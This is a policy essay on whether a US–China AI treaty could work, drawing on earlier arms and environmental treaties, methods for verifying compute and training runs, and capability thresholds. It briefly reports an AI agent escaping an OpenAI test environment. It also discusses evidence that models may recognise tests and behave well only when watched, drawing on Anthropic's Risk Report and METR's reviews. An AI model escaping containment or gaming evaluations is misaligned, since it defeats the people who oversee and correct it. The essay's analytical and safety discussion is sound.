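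The game's ending probably encourages cheating too. Players know that the session is nearly over, so they have little reason to protect their reputation, as in Abraham and colleagues' account of a known last round. When the teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could privately ask each one whether it wanted to break it. But a real government would have to hide the breach from its own officials and foreign spies, and face the consequences.

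Unlike most of the models, the games show that states can change their minds. When a simulated American election moved the presidency from a Democrat to a Republican, trust and agreements usually suffered. But even American players found it hard to switch between the two roles, so this result may reflect the players' own politics. Roussel and colleagues accept that their model treats each state as a single rational actor, while a real president also has to win elections.

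Neither the models nor the games can measure the payoffs of real governments. Nobody has observed what the United States or China would give up to avoid a catastrophe, or how much either thinks it would gain by reaching AGI first. Two officials could accept Abraham and colleagues' formula but recommend opposite policies because they disagree about the shared harm from rushing.

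## What earlier treaties achieved

Game theorists have to assume how much governments would give up for safety, but past treaties show what some governments did give up and whether they kept their commitments. Researchers have studied this record through statistical analyses of many treaties and histories of a few treaties on dangerous technologies.

### Whether treaties work in general

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of treaties' effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, statistically combining the results of earlier studies. As Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, but only 82 gave enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

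Treaties on trade and finance generally did what they were meant to do. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no significant effect overall, and some may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman link the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, to an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit because breaking them has few consequences.

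The study is better at showing whether treaties had an effect than how large it was. To compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). An effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 gives a Z of 2, and so does an effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.5. Some treaties may also look ineffective only because nobody has studied them well.

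Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies, was the only design choice linked to better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, which counts against texts such as the Paris Call that rely mainly on disclosure. Inspections may still be useful, though. In the inspection model described earlier, even perfect detection deters nobody without a penalty, so transparency could show no effect in the data and still be essential to a treaty that has penalties.

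Treaties also did better when fewer countries negotiated them, especially fewer than about five. That seems to favour a deal between the United States and China over one among all UN members. But Poirier suggests that small groups may succeed because their members already think alike, which the United States and China do not. The treaties' effects were largest when researchers measured them around the time of signing. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change behaviour, though governments may also tend to sign when they are already changing course.

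### The selection problem and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The effects of treaties are hard to measure because states choose which ones to join. Suppose 90 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and join a treaty against them, while the ten that want the weapons stay out. Membership would then predict restraint perfectly, even if the treaty had changed nothing.

Most of the research on this problem is about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu listed 13 statistical studies of the treaty, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. Six studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

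In 2016 Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for selection. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were very similar on this and other measures. Non-members had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members.

CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but does not consider it proof. Governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide it, so no dataset can fully capture what states intend. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that unmeasured differences between states would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result. Smaller differences could still mean the true effect is less than sixfold.

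Even a treaty that only revealed states' intentions would be somewhat useful, because a refusal to join would warn the others. But it would not slow a race between states already determined to compete.

### Why rivals rarely limit their arms

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why states don't save money by agreeing to arm less. It combines a formal model with archival evidence on Iraq's weapons programmes from 1990 to 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The study explains when agreements happen but does not estimate how much they reduce arming.

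Its answer is that inspections thorough enough to deter cheating may also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Suppose a state would cheat unless inspectors had at least a 60% chance of catching it. If it could safely allow only enough access for a 40% chance, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides. In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, however tempting it was to cheat.

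Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, so only inspectors could tell whether a country was keeping to a limit. Inspectors had done this in Germany after the First World War, but Britain refused to admit them because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war materials were. The naval treaties restrained spending on large warships until the mid-1930s, while countries continued to build up other arms.

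Better inspection methods can sometimes make a treaty possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators agreed on narrower inspections after the United States devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987.

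Governments sometimes refuse to admit inspectors for reasons other than guilt. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons. If China or the United States kept inspectors out of an AI laboratory, the other government could make the same mistake.

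*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for failure: the United States wants stability, while its rivals want to overturn the existing order. The missile treaty is evidence against this explanation, because the two superpowers had opposed aims and still destroyed a whole class of weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that good enough monitoring removes the need for trust.

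Trachtenberg's view is more persuasive as an account of why agreements break down. Russia halted American inspections under New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in 2022, and suspended its participation the next year. President Putin cited Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. An AI agreement between the United States and China could end the same way over Taiwan.

### Four treaties compared

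*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares several agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses. The table lists three of them alongside the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

| Treaty and year it took effect | What it limits | How others check | What joiners gain | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five recognised powers | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections | Peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament | Nine states now have the weapons; one member left and built them |
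| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | All biological weapons | States' own reports, with no inspections | The same promise from rivals | The Soviet Union cheated until 1991 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | All chemical weapons | Routine and short-notice inspections | Support for peaceful chemistry | Inspectors oversaw the destruction of weapons; Syria kept using them |
| Montreal Protocol, 1989 | Gases that damage the ozone layer | States' own reports on production and trade | Continued trade in the gases, and money for poorer states to switch | States phased out 98% of the substances |

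The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a country can evade a treaty that has no inspections. The Soviet Union began a secret weapons programme called Biopreparat in 1973, the year after the treaty opened for signature. It employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some of its agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western intelligence agencies learned the programme's size only when two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

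Governments later considered adding inspections. The United States rejected the proposed system in 2001, partly because a country could still hide work at undeclared sites and partly because inspectors might expose companies' secrets. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face both objections.

The chemical treaty gives inspectors much more power. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and the inspected state cannot refuse. Inspectors can start within 12 hours of giving notice, and only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's 41-member council can stop them.

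These powers did not end the use of chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 but kept using them, and members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Russia used its veto on the UN Security Council to protect Syria from stronger measures. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, but the Syrian case supports Poirier and Hoffman's emphasis on penalties. The United States and China also have vetoes on the Security Council, so an AI agency modelled on the IAEA could not punish either country through the Council.

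Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that no state has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea withdrew from the treaty three years before its first nuclear test.

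Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1991, after the Gulf War, investigators found a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for a weapon. The agency's inspectors had concentrated on the facilities that Iraq declared. The IAEA then committed to looking for undeclared facilities too, and 133 countries have accepted an additional protocol that gives it more access. But it still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

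Enforcement depends on governments, which can change their minds. After an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, years of sanctions and talks led to a 2015 deal that limited the programme. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually reduced its compliance. The dispute later turned violent, and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. An AI agreement could suffer in the same way if one American president signed it and the next abandoned it.

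The Montreal Protocol has the strongest results of the four. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* describes most environmental treaties as failures and the protocol as a notable exception. The ozone-depleting gases it controls also warm the climate, and Zaelke's *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (2026) credits the treaty with protecting both the ozone layer and the climate.

The Montreal Protocol bars members from trading the controlled gases with non-members, so countries that stay out lose that trade. Richer states pay into a fund that covers the extra cost of switching for poorer ones. Companies could also develop substitutes that cooled a refrigerator nearly as well. An AI treaty could copy the trade rule and the fund, but nobody has a safe substitute that does the same work as a frontier model.

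### What happened to civilian development

Civilian development continued under all four treaties. The nuclear and chemical treaties support peaceful uses, and biology has advanced so fast that it has been hard to keep the Biological Weapons Convention up to date. Refrigerator makers changed the gases they used and stayed in business. The treaties may still have slowed growth, but nobody can observe how these industries would have grown without them.

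Sharing civilian nuclear technology also carried a risk. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear deals signed between 1950 and 2000 and finds that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Some may have sought the help because they already wanted a bomb, but the risk is real either way. An AI treaty that rewarded members with chips or advanced models could strengthen a state that later left.

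The four treaties did relatively little harm to industry because they ban weapons or a replaceable product. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have made armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles. Spies could then have checked compliance without having to tell lorries from military transport, but everyone would have lost the use of lorries. The superintelligence treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues involves a similar trade-off, since its ban on large training runs would avoid arguments over what a model was for but would also prevent the training of useful models.

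### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. It would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Several proposals for a joint AI laboratory have a similar aim.

Governments took such ideas seriously for a few years after Hiroshima. Support then faded as the Cold War began, states worried about their sovereignty, and secrecy and American domestic politics got in the way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

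China could see a joint AI laboratory the same way if Americans supplied most of its models and chips. It might be more willing to join if it had an equal say in running the laboratory, but the United States would then have to share its lead with its main rival.

The plan never came into force, so how it would have affected civilian nuclear power is unknown. Countries that wanted reactors might have depended on the international organisation's decisions about fuel.

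According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from catching up. By this reasoning, the United States and China may have to become more evenly matched, or more frightened of AI, before they agree on limits. Any treaty they then wrote might serve their own interests better than those of other countries. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, Argentina called the nuclear treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed" because the five recognised powers kept their weapons while everyone else gave up the right to them.

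### How far the comparisons apply to AI

Critics of these analogies argue that AI lacks the features that made nuclear controls workable. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which states produce slowly in large plants that inspectors can visit. Anyone can copy an AI model's parameters in minutes once a developer has released them. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while the same AI model might repair software for a hospital and attack software for an army. Governments ran the first nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. Hiroshima left little doubt about what a nuclear weapon could do, but experts still disagree about the danger from AI.

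Coe and Vaynman's history strengthens this case. The interwar powers failed to limit aircraft because civilian and military production overlapped, and in that respect AI is more like aircraft than battleships or bombs.

AI hardware is more promising to verify because a few suppliers make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore concentrates on rules for AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. It argues that checking compliance with such rules could become no harder than the checks already achieved under nuclear treaties, if governments prepare the methods in advance.

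However, chips emit no radiation that inspectors could detect. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, more of the dangerous work will fit into buildings that nobody notices.

The leading role of private firms in AI could help a treaty as well as hinder it. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that inspections are safer for a state when the sites belong to civilian firms and hold no military secrets. Commercial AI laboratories would fit that description better than missile factories do, unless they also worked for their country's armed forces. But a laboratory's most valuable secrets are its methods and its models' parameters, and an inspector who stole them would take the capability that the treaty was meant to control.

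*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends the nuclear comparison on narrower grounds. It accepts that no analogy fully captures AI, but argues that nuclear history offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building ways to check on each other. Baker counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two major ones for other weapons.

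Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and argues that this history can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which mistakes to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good reason to study that history, but it does not show that an agency copied from the IAEA would work for AI.

AI changes quickly, which is another reason not to copy old treaties too closely. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, members must agree unanimously on the list of controlled goods. Russia has used this rule to block updates, and other members have had to introduce export controls outside the agreement. Limits on AI would need revising far more often than limits on battleships, so a treaty that let any member veto a revision could be out of date within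 a few years.

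## Whether compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement might need to find out how much computing power a developer used, what the developer used it for, and whether the resulting model is safe. They could start counting chips now, but most tools for checking what the chips did still need years of work, and no test can yet show that a very capable model is safe.

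Proposed agreements differ in what they would require inspectors to check. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would have to measure computing and tell training apart from other work, but would not have to judge any model. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also needs reliable safety tests, because its pauses depend on the results. A plain limit on computing is therefore easier to verify.

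### Where cheating could happen

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from a rule that anyone with a large number of AI chips must declare the chips and what they do. A company or government could then cheat in four ways:

- give a false account of its work
- describe its work truthfully and hope that nobody notices it breaks a rule
- run undeclared work in a declared data centre
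- hide a data centre, or many small groups of chips

A cheat would choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect, so an inspection system is only about as good as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors had a 90% chance of catching each of false accounts, forbidden work and undeclared jobs, but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. The overall chance of catching a cheat would be about 30%, slightly below the 32% that deterred cheating in Gan's model.

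Baker and colleagues consider only activities that would use thousands of advanced chips for several months. This limit spares universities and small firms, but it also leaves out harm that needs little computing power, such as a few criminals using a stolen copy of a frontier model.

### Counting the chips

A chip registry records who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Owners report their chips, inspectors visit data centres to check a random sample, and cameras can show whether anyone has moved the chips between visits. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that inspections could begin immediately and that a registry would take less than a year to set up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready to use, but describes it as labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site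 continuously.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each batch from the factory to a data centre. But millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them.

Auditors may be able to do some inspections remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs in which an auditor directs staff around a data centre to confirm where restricted chips are. The paper proposes these checks for American export controls, and using them there would also test whether they could work in a wider agreement.

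Chips could also help to prove their own location. A server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond and no signal can travel faster, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most this far away:

300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Several servers in different places can narrow down where the chip could be. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because another device could then answer for it. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and expected secure ones to take at least two years.

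One proposal is to track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because a country could spread a large training run over several smaller sites. Tracking has gaps too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether someone could use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement.

### Checking what the chips did

Counting chips does not show whether they were used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. One way to find out is for the developer to save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data it used, and for inspectors to repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether they get nearly the same result. Yonadav Shavit proposed this kind of check in a 2023 paper on monitoring large training runs, and later studies build on it.

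If a share *p* of the record is false and inspectors repeat *k* stretches, their chance of picking at least one false stretch is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When 2% of a long record is false, checking 50 samples gives a 64% chance of finding a false stretch, and checking 150 gives a 95% chance. Inspectors can therefore check a very expensive training run at a small fraction of its cost. But these odds hold only if inspectors recognise a false stretch when they rerun it. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fake results that pass inspection, and they list better tests for such fakes as an unsolved problem.

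Inspectors also have to make sure that the records cover everything the chips did. In compute accounting, they compare the work that a data centre has declared with the work its chips could have done. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 5%. The work they might miss is:

0.05 × 10,000 × (7.8 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations

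That is less than the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but almost four times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. A treaty with a lower threshold needs more precise inspections.

External sensors could make the estimates more precise. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that record how much power chips use or what data passes between them. Engineers could add these sensors to existing chips, and both sides could examine the design for hidden functions. Keeping errors small might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of them. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less exact.

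Researchers have begun to test such measurements. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), they recorded the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew while it trained models, answered queries and did work unrelated to AI. In some recordings they hid periods of training inside work declared as answering queries. Checking a single chip that the researchers control is much easier than checking a data centre whose operator is trying to deceive inspectors.

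*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, so that inspectors do not need a device on each chip. Inspectors can compare the recording with the operator's declarations, but it cannot reveal computers that the operator never declared.

Chips could instead keep signed records of their own work. This would give inspectors the clearest view, but only if owners could not break the chips' security. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's relevant security features in 2024. Engineers often cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

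Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a simpler measure, limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data with each other. Chips running a model to answer questions send out only text, while chips training a model together must exchange far more data. A group of 128 chips with a slow outside connection could therefore serve customers but could not efficiently join a larger training run. The limit would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, though inspectors would have to check that nobody had added a faster connection.

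### Evidence from people

Building a frontier model takes many people, and any of them might reveal a breach. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors named by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 named by Google DeepMind for Gemini. A whistleblower programme could offer staff rewards, anonymity and regular meetings with inspectors. Interviews could reveal inconsistencies between staff members' accounts. Intelligence agencies can also look for evidence without the other government's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies.

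These methods need no new hardware, so governments could adopt them quickly. But nobody knows how well they would work against a government that shared its secret with only a small, closely watched group. AI agents also do more of the engineering each year, which leaves fewer people who know what a laboratory is building. Developers could train the agents to report violations, but a developer that planned to cheat could remove that training. The people who build and maintain data centres may remain useful witnesses for longer than the engineers.

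### How soon the tools could be ready

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024, except where it names another study.

| Method | What it helps to establish | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Number and location of declared chips | Usable immediately | Needs access and many inspectors |
| Chip registry | Who owns the chips and where they are | Less than a year | Millions of chips already in use |
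| Secure location checks built into chips | Where chips are | At least two years | Someone might extract a chip's key |
| Secure devices added to existing chips | Where chips are and what they do | One to two years to develop, about one more to make and fit | Each side must trust the device |
| Repeating samples of training | Whether declared work took place | Needs more research; no date, according to Baker and colleagues | Convincing fakes |
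| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any of the above | Little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues | Small, loyal groups can keep secrets |

These estimates assume that someone does the work. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on one leading type of add-on device, which is very little for equipment that has to resist a major power's intelligence services. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that the highest level of assurance could not yet be achieved. That level would combine short-notice inspections, tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception.

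Governments could make up for some missing technology by giving inspectors more access. If inspectors can stay in a data centre and watch the chips, they have less need for chips that report their own location. Scher and Thiergart therefore think countries could verify many agreements soon if they had the political will. That is probably right for limits on the number of chips, but access helps less when inspectors don't know what to look for.

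### Why a fixed compute threshold weakens

Even accurate measurements would tell inspectors less each year, since training keeps getting more efficient. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the improvement at about sixfold a year, against the threefold that Scher and colleagues assumed. A capability that needed 10²⁵ operations would then need this many two years later:

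10²⁵ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²³ operations

Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 chips unmonitored. Sixteen chips would take about 20 years to perform the original amount of computation, but 16 chips starting two years later could reach the same capability in about 200 days. At the sixfold rate, the computation needed to match a model at their ban threshold would fall below the threshold for approval after about 2.6 years instead of 4.2.

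Figures from Anthropic also suggest that operation counts are a poor guide to capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that most of the recent growth in model capabilities has come from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶, the lower of the two figures suggested for the Global Compact, would not have covered them.

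Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude have typically been too high, so governments could not safely rely on outsiders' guesses. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run, so a cap on a country's total chips might restrain it for longer than a cap on each model's training compute.

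A treaty could lower its compute thresholds regularly, but inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, including many with harmless uses. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed compute threshold can hold back a capability indefinitely. They would use inspection to find out what the newest models can do, so that governments can prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

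### Limits based on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting capability more directly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want AI laboratories to agree on how far their systems may exceed human abilities. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and the first would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

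OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely options. Developers often give the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, so:

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

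More efficient pretraining lowers perplexity just as extra chips do, so a developer could not use it to evade a limit based on perplexity. For this reason, one commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a better basis for a limit than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own scores, although competitors can use them to judge its progress.

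Kaplan published Anthropic's scores in reply and offered to collaborate, but objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. A cap on loss alone would encourage laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

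In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates how much progress could continue under such a cap by comparing models whose parameters are public. When perplexity stayed the same, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading laboratories followed the same pattern, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that they would, especially if the cap led them to put all their effort into other methods. Still, even a modest slowdown would give safety researchers more time.

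Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game. Each laboratory measures it on different private code, so Anthropic's scores cannot be compared with OpenAI's. A neutral body could keep a secret collection of text and test every model on it, but laboratories would have to let it run their unreleased models.

OpenAI's proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check it or include a penalty. The company reports that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result. It argues that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. Without outside checks, however, those competitors have to rely on the company's word that it paused.

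### Judging whether a model is safe

Two equally capable models can differ in how dangerous they are, because one may have better safeguards or behave more reliably. A recent review of Anthropic's models shows that such differences are hard to establish even with the developer's help.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when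 it recognises a test would pass without being safe.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, which evaluates frontier models. Their best guess in October was that the risk had been low as of July. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. A model that cannot carry out a complex plan without being caught is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever it is trying to do.

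They could not rely on the other parts of the argument in the same way. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The argument that models are safe because their capabilities are limited holds only until the models improve. If a treaty accepted this argument for today's models, inspectors would need a different one for later models, and neither METR nor Anthropic has shown that such an argument would be ready in time.

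The October review was fairly brief. METR relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. METR had far more private data for a November review of the risk that AI could automate its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

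METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier edition of the report from February, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. So a developer and an outside expert can read the same evidence differently even when they are cooperating. If American and Chinese inspectors disagreed in this way, each government might suspect the other of using safety as an excuse to hold back a rival's models.

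### Inspectors and secrets

Some checks reveal much less than others. A chip count reveals little beyond the size and location of data centres. Disclosing their locations could make data centres military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. To check what the chips were used for, inspectors may need to examine the model parameters, training data and code directly.

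Confidential computing can reduce the exposure. Both sides agree on a test program, a protected chip runs it on encrypted data, and only the result comes out. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. If neither side trusts the other's chips, they could set up a small group of computers that both guard. The inspecting side would supply and run the machines, and the inspected side would control the space around them and everything that left it.

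A check could report only pass or fail. That would work for checking how many operations a training run used, but not for the kind of review METR carried out, because evaluators need to follow up on what they find, and each intermediate result they see reveals a little more information. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might one day investigate freely and then have their memories wiped. Each side would first have to be convinced that the auditor was competent and that the other side had not tampered with it.

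Anthropic plans to rely on people for these checks for now. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces that the company will bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk staff. The evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor things like how the company divides its compute.

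A company can choose evaluators it trusts, but neither the US nor the Chinese government would readily give the other's officials the same access. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Both sides might find these interviewers more acceptable, but the interviewers would need to understand frontier models well enough to notice a misleading answer. Many people with that knowledge probably already work for the laboratories or governments they would have to inspect.

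## Whether other countries have followed the EU

An AI treaty would need governments to sign it and inspectors they all trust. EU rules could spread without either if companies applied them worldwide or other legislatures copied them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. According to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, the drafters of the AI Act presented the law as the next example. Enough has happened since then to partly test whether it is one.

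### How a European rule travels

The usual model for how EU rules spread abroad is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* explains that many websites ask visitors everywhere for consent to cookies because one process is simpler than two. Scholars call this spread through companies the de facto effect. The de jure effect follows when other countries pass similar laws, partly because multinational firms dislike conflicting rules.

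Bradford's account of the company route has five conditions. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to write and enforce good rules, and stricter rules than other places. The other two are inelasticity and non-divisibility. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* defines inelasticity as producers' limited ability to move their business away from the regulated market, and non-divisibility as the difficulty of separating what they supply to Europe from what they supply elsewhere.

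*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adapted these conditions to the draft AI Act. A company first decides whether the EU is still worth serving, and then whether to sell the EU version elsewhere. For example, a company that earns €40 million a year from a hiring tool in the EU would stay if compliance cost €15 million. If maintaining a separate version for other markets would cost €8 million a year, while selling the compliant version there would lose only €5 million, the company would sell the compliant version everywhere. If the compliant version lacked a feature that customers outside the EU wanted and lost €20 million in sales, the company would keep both versions.

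Legislatures elsewhere can follow the EU for several reasons. They may think its law is good, or the EU may promote it in international bodies. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rule at home, so that local competitors bear the cost too, but Siegmann and Anderljung knew of only one EU regulation, on environmental management, that had spread this way. The EU can also make trade conditional on equivalent rules, though they thought this implausible for the AI Act.

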